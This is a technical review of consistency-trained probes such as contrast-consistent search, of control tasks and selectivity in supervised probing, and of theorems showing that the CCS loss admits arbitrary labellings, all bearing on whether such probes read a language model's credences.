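# Do consistency-trained probes find a language model's credences or impose coherence on arbitrary features?

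## How consistency-trained probes work and what is disputed about them

A consistency-trained probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1. Its training uses no labels marking which statements are true. Instead, it rewards outputs that fit together as probabilities should, for instance when the numbers for a statement and its negation add up to one. Some researchers interpret these numbers as the language model's degrees of belief. Critics respond that a probe can score equally well in training by tracking something other than belief, and that sums of one are weak evidence of belief because the probe was trained to produce them.

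A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network recomputes the list, mixing in information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers usually take the activation of the last token because it can hold information about the whole sentence, such as "The earth is round." A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far an activation lies along it.

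A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For example, a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow requires a credence of 0.3 in no rain, and the credence in rain and wind together cannot exceed 0.7. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also ask that credences stay the same under rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same number as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Economists can measure a person's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but neither method works on a language model, which cannot receive the money. Asking the model is not much better, since its reply is just more generated text, so researchers are interested in looking inside the model instead.

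### The CCS procedure

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for training such a probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in whether they affirm or deny a proposition, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activation at the last token of each, written here as x⁺ and x⁻.

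These two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The probe is meant to find the difference in truth, but the difference in endings is much easier to find. CCS therefore subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" group. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart by their means.

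This normalisation can fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt CCS on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations as contrast pairs. Their probes reached a low loss but classified only 50% to 57% of the statements correctly. At one layer the average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. The probes that produced these outputs were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could still exploit other differences between the two groups after normalisation had equalised their average activations.

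The probe itself is p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b), where θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over all the pairs:

- consistency term: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence term: [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The outputs sum to 1.1, and the squared excess over one, 0.1² = 0.01, is added to the loss. The square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, is added too. To get the probability that the answer is yes, CCS averages 0.9 from the "Yes" text and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the "No" text, which gives 0.85.

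| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency term | Confidence term | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The row with 0.5 twice shows why the confidence term is needed, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies the consistency term perfectly. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that outputs can stay near 0.5 along any direction in which the activations barely vary, and that their consistency is then meaningless. Outputs near zero for both texts would satisfy the confidence term, but the consistency term penalises them. The original confidence term also favoured low outputs over high ones for no good reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023),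 in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this with a symmetric version, which Schouten and Bloem also use.

Training does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes each output p to 1 − p without changing the loss. Outputs of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" would become 0.1 and 0.9. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. This introduces a little supervision and prevents any probe from scoring below 50%. A probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would therefore average about 52%.

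Burns and colleagues sketched a way to fix the sign without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends of the probe's scale, one must be true and the other false, so "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. Where the probe places these compound statements shows which end means true. This works only if the model handles "and" and "or" properly. Later evaluations have mostly kept the shortcut of using labels to choose the sign. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still subtract the group means and pick whichever sign ranks the true statements higher.

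### What the original tests found

The 2022 experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Prompting the model and taking the answer it gave the higher probability reached 62.8%, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues adjusted the method so that both answers came up equally often. A supervised probe reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets.

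Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a string of absurd question-and-answer examples before each question. For the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model looked as if it represented the right answer while outputting the wrong one, but Burns and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the oddity of the prefix may have caused the drop. Their simplest alternative to CCS used the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It had no probability law in its objective and reached 70.1% accuracy.

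CCS is now dated as a way of getting correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and reports that it beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points on three benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues found no unsupervised technique that worked reliably once a dataset contained a feature more prominent than truth. The interpretation of CCS outputs as beliefs has lasted better. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, treat a CCS output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true, and use it to look for harmful beliefs behind harmless-looking text. They add that the scores are not probabilities in the classical sense, since the outputs for contradictory statements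 need not sum to one.

### The argument for reading outputs as credences

The argument for that reading has three premises: a language model has credences, those credences are roughly coherent, and few other features of its activations are coherent in the same way. If all three are true, training a probe for coherence will lead it to the credences.

It is reasonable to assume that language models have credences, but this is not certain. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that keeping track of what is true would help a system predict text, much as it helps people with very different goals, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. A model's credences need not be perfectly coherent, since human beliefs are not either. CCS also requires that the model actually evaluate the statement it is given and that the result lie along a direction a simple probe can find. Burns and colleagues state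 this condition and say that it is unclear when it holds.

The case that consistency-trained probes find a model's credences depends mostly on few other features satisfying the same consistency constraints. Burns and colleagues thought it unlikely that many would. Farquhar and colleagues have since proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the minimum loss. Their proof shows that such probes exist, but not whether they can be linear or whether training would find them.

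The last premise therefore depends on which of the many low-loss solutions training tends to find, and we need experiments to settle that. The best early evidence for the premise was that probes trained on Amazon product reviews transferred to other tasks. They averaged 71.8% accuracy on those tasks, slightly better than probes trained on each task separately, which is hard to explain if CCS had only picked up a quirk of one dataset. This suggests that CCS found a feature common to many tasks, but not necessarily a credence.

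Even a probe that finds the right direction in the activations could give the wrong degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe which outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's actual degree of confidence. As the table shows, this change reduces the confidence term from 0.16 to almost zero. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, by contrast, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual credence. The CCS loss is not such a rule and could not easily become one, because scoring a forecast requires knowing what turned out to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best recover which statements a model accepts. Burns and colleagues listed calibration of the probabilities among the improvements still to make.

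### Discovery, misidentification and construction

A trained probe's coherent outputs have three possible explanations. In discovery, the probe reads credences that the model represents. In misidentification, it reads a different feature that the model represents. In construction, the coherent pattern comes from fitting the probe, not from anything the model represents as such.

Discovery is easiest to picture when the correct credences can be calculated. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov processes, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on a state that never appears in the text. An ideal observer can compute the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. Linear probes fitted to 1,000 positions recovered these probabilities at 4,000 other positions, and did so better than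 probes fitted to shuffled or random targets. The experiment did not test consistency training, because the probes were trained with the correct probabilities as labels. If a probe trained only for coherence recovered the same probabilities, it would be natural to say it had discovered the model's credences. But for one of the processes, the hidden-state probabilities are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two the model represents.

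Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of misidentification. They inserted a remark into film reviews saying, at random, either that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinion is coherent, since if she thinks a review is positive she does not think it is negative, and the model clearly represents it, but it is not the model's own verdict on the review.

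A simple example shows how a probe can impose coherence on arbitrary features. Suppose there are 100 contrast pairs, which give 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and coin tosses decide which member of each pair counts as "yes". Because a linear probe has far more weights than there are activations, it can almost always match that assignment exactly, with outputs near 1 for the "yes" member and near 0 for the other. Its loss will be close to zero, even though nothing in the language model corresponds to the coin tosses. The activations could have come from a network that was never trained on text. Researchers who train probes with labels face the same problem, and they use control tasks, which have random answers, to measure how much a probe can learn through its own capacity.

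Accuracy tests catch crude failures, since a coin-toss probe will fail on new questions and a probe for Alice's opinion will fail whenever she is wrong. But these tests need questions whose answers are settled, and on such questions many properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, among them "true and easily verified online", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that reads any of these will score about as well as one that reads the model's credence. A probe can also score well by constructing a verdict that the model doesn't represent as a whole anywhere. For example, an activation may hold many small traces of whether the proposed answer suits particular words in a film review, and the probe can add them up.

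An experiment with supervised probes in the same paper shows how badly a good score can mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on labelled true and false statements from several subjects. Almost none of the statements contained a negation. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. They had learned something that correlated positively with truth in the statements without negation and negatively in the negated ones.

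A poor score does not prove that a probe has missed the model's credences either. If a model's training text repeats a misconception, the model may give it a high credence, and a probe that read this credence accurately would be marked wrong.

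## Control tasks and selectivity in supervised probing

Before CCS existed, researchers who trained probes with labels already worried that a probe might construct a feature rather than find one in the model. They mostly studied grammar. A probe would predict from a word's activation whether the word was a noun or a verb, and high accuracy counted as evidence that the language model represents parts of speech. But an activation can preserve almost all the information about the word and the sentence around it, so a large classifier with plenty of training examples could learn the grammar itself and score well even if the language model had done no grammatical analysis. As Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, if activations lose no information about the text, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

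Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on an untrained network tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on a trained one. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so its probes must have learned much of the tagging themselves.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem by giving the probe a second task whose answers the language model could not have learned. In these control tasks, each distinct word gets a random answer that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb and "run" always as a preposition. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its answer. The memorised answers also work on new sentences, except for words the probe did not see in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

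Hewitt and Liang built two control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag from the 45 real tags, drawn in roughly the proportions in which those tags occur. For dependency edge prediction, in which the probe identifies the word that each word grammatically depends on, they randomly gave every distinct word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and the probes trained on 39,832 sentences of news text. The results below, in per cent, are for probes with default settings. The hidden layers have 1,000 units each, and the bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.

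| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

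On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and control accuracy by more than 21 points, so the small gain in real accuracy could easily come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorises, since it gets 71.2% of the random tags right. On dependencies the results are less clear, because the probes with hidden layers are several points more accurate than the bilinear one. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, the probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), but the probe with one hidden layer was not (90.5%). Some information about sentence structure may therefore be present in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

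Shrinking the hidden layer effectively restored selectivity. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer probe still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. A penalty on large weights worked for both tasks at the right strength, which was hard to guess in advance. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly failed to help the probes that needed it. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered part-of-speech selectivity for both probes with hidden layers, although it raised selectivity to 29.8 for the linear probe and 16.7 for the bilinear probe.

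The probes also made different errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the one-hidden-layer probe tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them into the wrong tag. If so, the probe constructed the tag itself from information that was present in the representation.

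Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, so a probe there can rely on memorised words. This reversal did not occur on dependencies, where the bilinear probe had both higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity on the first layer.

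### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds a property and a probe that learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

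Here T is the label, R is the activation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average log loss can only overestimate H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, and there is no reason to limit its complexity.

Under this definition, activations cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence they came from, because processing data can destroy information but never create it. If every sentence also produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the two hold exactly the same information about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

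The same proof applies to the truth of statements. The activations for "The earth is round" hold as much information about whether the earth is round as the sentence does. This is true even of an untrained network, provided that it gives different sentences different activations. Finding information about truth in a model's activations is therefore not evidence that the model has credences. It is more useful to ask whether the model has put that information into a form that is easier to use than the text.

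Pimentel and colleagues measured how much the context of a word adds. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Uncertainty about English parts of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits from context. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. The true difference cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also determine the word, so the probes must have failed to extract all the information with limited training data. Ease of extraction therefore affected the results even though the study was designed to measure information.

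Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve a control task almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memory when so much of knowing a language is remembering words. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure information, but it does less to answer Hewitt and Liang's worry that the language model is credited with what the probe learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers may care about ease of extraction, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

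Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure it. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
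2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 costs one bit and one predicted with 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

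The total is the description length. If the activations contain a simple regularity, the probe finds it early, and every later portion takes fewer bits. If the probe has to memorise each word separately, the reduction comes late. A second version transmits the probe's weights and counts their bits in the total, so a more complicated probe gives a longer description. The two versions gave similar results.

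Voita and Titov applied their measure to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using the probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without context. The code lengths are in kilobits, for the version of the measure described above. A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely for every word would be about 5,100 kilobits long.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Length, real | Length, control |
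|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags of the control task than on the real tags, so its selectivity was negative, but describing the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits. When the training method could prune unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. At layer 0, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter description with all ten.

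Selectivity was higher at ELMo's second layer, but the real tags have a shorter description at the first. The underlying findings are still compatible, because both studies found random tags harder to learn from the second layer, as one would expect if word identity is harder to read there. That difficulty raises selectivity without making parts of speech any easier to read. High selectivity can therefore result from random tags being hard to memorise as well as from a clear representation of the property.

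### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption with a method that trains no classifier on top of the model. They placed a prefix of 200 trainable vectors in front of the input, left GPT-2 unchanged, and took its next-token prediction as the answer. Each tag had its own new symbol with a fixed, random representation.

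Prompting reached 94.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random tags. A probe with hidden layers reached 94.0% and 69.6%, and a linear probe 89.6% and 48.8%. By the usual calculation, prompting was the least selective of the three. Li and colleagues also reset GPT-2's weights to random values and retrained the prompt and both probes. Prompting then got 7.7% of the random tags right, barely more than the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The probe with hidden layers fell to 45.7% and the linear probe to 35.8%.

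Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since replacing the model changed it so much. The differences between ELMo's layers had already suggested this. GPT-2 cannot have represented the random tags, but it did represent each word's identity, and a method that can use that information will do well on the control task. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the model makes words easy to identify.

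The experiment does not prove that prompting learns little by itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix has trained parameters and could learn part of the task. The prefix also works through the network's layers, so random weights may prevent it from learning anything, while an ordinary probe can still fit a classifier to the layers' output. Prompting's poor score on the untrained model may therefore reflect its reliance on a working network rather than how little it can learn when it has one.

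### How researchers use the controls now

Control tasks are now a standard recommendation. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call for them in any probing study, along with simple probes and separate tests of whether the model uses the information the probe finds. But random labels for words make little sense when the probe's input is a step in a chain of reasoning, so researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect the probe is using.

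Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a careful example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded which activations made the answer correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe could have scored well by detecting position alone.

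Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes. For one, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. For the other, they shuffled the real outcomes among activations at the same position, so that a probe could learn each position's success rate but not which activations went with a success. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls. Position therefore explains some of the score but not all of it. On one task with a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe scored only 0.52, no better than the random-label control.

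The control can also show that a high score is uninformative. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with a hidden layer to recover the answers to simple tasks, and counted a success when the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked words. For the typical colours of objects, probes on six models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. Control probes trained on shuffled answers did about as well or better, because there are few common colours and ten guesses cover most of them, so Nadaf rejected all six results. When the task was to name an object's category, one model's probe succeeded 94% of the time and its control 17%. The activations may still encode colour despite the rejected results, since applying the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, with no trained probe, recovered some colours in several of the models.

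Selectivity can also be negative because the control task is easier than the real one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two models through training, using control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's. On two sentence-structure tasks, selectivity rose steadily but stayed below zero at every stage. The probes were learning something about sentence structure, but the control was easier because its random labels depended only on the word, which was easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended on context.

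### What carries over to probes trained without labels

Random labels cannot serve as a control for CCS because it trains the probe without labels. Shuffling them would change only the probe's score and perhaps the choice of sign. Training also barely uses the difference between "Yes" and "No." Swapping the two texts in a pair leaves both terms of the CCS loss unchanged, so which text is "Yes" and which is "No" matters only for the group means that CCS subtracts beforehand. A null control for CCS therefore has to alter the activations or the pairing, for instance by using an untrained network or mismatched pairs.

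The lesson about memorisation applies more directly to CCS. A CCS probe is usually linear and has a single output, so it has less capacity than any of Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, but it can still fit random labels when there are few pairs. Nadaf's much larger probes show how misleading a good fit to the training data can be. Of the 591 probes that had the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples, 426 did so for fewer than 10% of the test examples.

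Testing on new statements removes most of the danger that a probe has simply memorised its training pairs. Wang and colleagues' control probes failed completely when the test set contained only word sequences absent from training. When CCS answers new questions well, memorised pairs cannot be the reason. The probe may still have combined weak signals, such as the signs of a plural and of a name in "Environmental Systems Co." Random labels are a poor test for this kind of construction because no such signals predict them.

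Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text is easier to adapt. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model saw test questions in training. Besides the random-label control, it compares these probes with the best classifier that one can build from surface differences between the texts. This comparison would have exposed Levinstein and Herrmann's negation detector, because checking each sentence for a negation would reproduce the detector's outputs almost exactly.

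Supervised probing and CCS differ most in how tightly training specifies the target. Labels for nouns and verbs specify what a probe should find, and the remaining doubt is whether the model already encodes the distinction or the probe learned it from the labels. CCS accepts any feature that divides the pairs confidently. Restricting it to linear probes excludes features that need a more complicated readout, but it does not favour credences over other features that lie along a direction. Description length would not favour credences either, because it favours whatever is easiest to extract, which may be a feature other than truth. A probe trained with labels to report Alice's opinion of a film could legitimately have high selectivity and a short description length.

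## What can be proved about the consistency objective

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about how little the CCS loss restricts a probe's answers. The theorems allow the probe to be any function that assigns each text a number from 0 to 1, and they assume nothing about the language model.

### Any labelling can reach the lowest loss

Take a list of yes-or-no questions and label each one 1 or 0 by any rule at all. The first theorem is that some probe answers every question according to these labels and has the lowest possible loss. If h is a question's label, the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. To prove the theorem, put these outputs into the loss:

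1. The outputs sum to h + (1 − h) = 1, so the consistency term is zero.
2. Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller output is always 0, so the confidence term is zero.
3. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss.
4. The averaged output is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, which is the label.

Suppose, for example, that the label is 1 when a question contains the letter "p" and 0 when it does not.

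| Question | Correct answer | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is seven a prime number? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Do fish have feathers? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The probe gets two of the four answers right, but it has the same loss as a probe that gets all four right. There are 16 ways to label four questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues used 600 training questions, and the number of ways to label them has 181 digits.

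A probe that only detected the letter "p" would not satisfy the consistency objective. It would output 1 for both texts about Paris, so the consistency term would be (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1. The probe in the table combines a fact about the question with the answer at the end of the text. A probe for truth has to do the same, since whether "Is Paris in Spain? No" is true depends on both the question and the "No".

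The labellings are also the only outputs with zero loss. If the consistency term is zero, the two outputs sum to one, and if the confidence term is also zero, one of them must be 0 and the other 1. So a probe whose output correctly matched a credence of 0.7 would have a higher loss than the probe for the letter "p". No actual probe reaches zero loss, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can get as close as its weights allow.

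### Changing the answers without changing the loss

The second theorem covers probes with any loss. For any probe and any labelling of the questions, there is a probe with exactly the same loss whose answers match the labelling. This new probe keeps both of the original probe's outputs on each question where the original answer agrees with the labelling, and replaces each output p with 1 − p where it disagrees.

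The consistency term stays the same because (1 − p(x⁺)) + (1 − p(x⁻)) − 1 is just p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 with its sign reversed, and the square removes the sign. The original confidence term can change, however. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the confidence term from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. The theorem therefore needs the symmetric version of the term:

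min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

Replacing each p with 1 − p only reorders the four numbers in this list, so the smallest stays the same. In the example, the smallest number is 0.1 before and after the replacement, while the averaged output moves from 0.85 to 0.15. Reversing the sign of a whole probe is guaranteed to preserve the original loss only when the probe's outputs sum to one.

The original term biases the probe toward low outputs, which is easiest to see when the probe outputs the same number k for every text. The loss is then (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4. The symmetric loss is lowest at both k = 0.4 and k = 0.6.

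The proof omits the case where the averaged output is exactly 0.5. Reversing the outputs leaves that average at 0.5, so the answer does not change. Reversing outputs therefore cannot turn a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything into an arbitrary classifier, but this matters little for trained probes, whose averaged output is rarely exactly 0.5.

The second theorem implies that whatever loss a truthful probe reaches, some absurd probe has an equally low loss (under the symmetric version). Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss can favour truth only if something else excludes the absurd probes.

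### What a linear probe can express

The main reply to these theorems is that the absurd probes may not be linear, and that training may not find them even if they are. Farquhar and colleagues grant both points. They think the probe that CCS finds depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than another that fits equally well. These biases could come from the prompt, the training algorithm or the language model, and the researchers know of no robust argument that any of them favours knowledge.

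The linear case is simple enough to work out. Call θ·x + b, the number that goes into the sigmoid, an activation's score. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), two outputs sum to one exactly when their scores are opposite:

θ·x⁺ + b = −(θ·x⁻ + b), which means θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) + 2b = 0

Now average this equation over all the training pairs. Subtracting the group means has given both groups a mean of zero, so the part with θ disappears and b must be zero. Exact consistency on the training set therefore requires

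θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0 for every pair.

Schouten and Bloem leave out the constant from the start and derive the same condition. They note that the sum x⁺ + x⁻ captures what the two texts have in common. The output of a consistent linear probe cannot depend on any of this shared content.

Exact consistency rules out many features. Suppose the model represents whether a question contains a "p" along some direction, and does so identically for texts ending in "Yes" and "No". This adds the same amount to both activations in a pair, so an exactly consistent probe cannot respond to it. To label new questions by the letter "p", the probe would need a direction along which activations are high when the question contains a "p" and the text ends in "Yes", or when the question has no "p" and the text ends in "No", and low otherwise. It is hard to see why a language model would represent that.

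Linearity excludes many absurd labellings but leaves rivals that a model might plausibly represent, such as whether an answer agrees with an opinion stated earlier in the text. Farquhar and colleagues' probe for Alice's opinion could have used this sort of feature.

Schouten and Bloem found such a rival, without planting one, in COPA, a dataset of questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They solved directly for the directions along which paired activations are most nearly opposite, relative to how much the activations vary, instead of training a probe step by step. On the best direction, the answers with the strongest scores described something bad at one end, such as "His guests went hungry", and something good at the other, such as "His guests were gracious". This direction did no better than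 chance at picking the right answer. The second-best direction picked it 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs.

### How many pairs a linear probe can fit

The coin-toss example depended on having few pairs, and a short derivation shows how few. Suppose there are n pairs and each activation consists of d numbers.

1. Subtracting the means makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, and the "No" activations too. The 2n activations therefore span at most 2(n − 1) dimensions.
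2. Assume that these two sums are the only linear relations among the activations, which requires 2(n − 1) ≤ d. A linear probe can then give the activations any scores at all, as long as the scores in each group sum to zero.
3. Take any labelling with k ones and n − k zeros, where neither number is zero. Choose a positive number c. Give a "Yes" text the score c/k if its label is 1 and −c/(n − k) if its label is 0. These scores sum to c − c = 0.
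4. Give each "No" text the opposite of its partner's score. These scores also sum to zero, every pair is exactly consistent, and the probe's answers match the labels.
5. Increase c. The outputs move towards 0 and 1, and the loss falls towards zero.

Six dimensions are enough for the four questions in the table. With c = 10, the scores are 5 and −5. These give outputs of about 0.993 and 0.007 and a loss below 0.0001.

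Mean-centring reliably prevents only one labelling, the constant one. A probe that answered "yes" to every question would have to score each "Yes" text higher than its partner, so the average score would be higher for the "Yes" group. But after mean-centring, both groups' averages equal b.

If each activation vector has 4,096 entries, the condition 2(n − 1) ≤ 4,096 allows up to 2,049 pairs. Up to that limit, a linear probe can fit every labelling except the two constant ones, and its outputs can be made as coherent and confident as desired. Coherence on a training set this small is therefore no evidence that the model represents credences, or any other feature with that structure.

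The assumption of linear independence can fail in real data. For example, if a question appears twice, the probe must give both copies the same label. It can still give very similar questions different labels, but it may need very large weights to do so.

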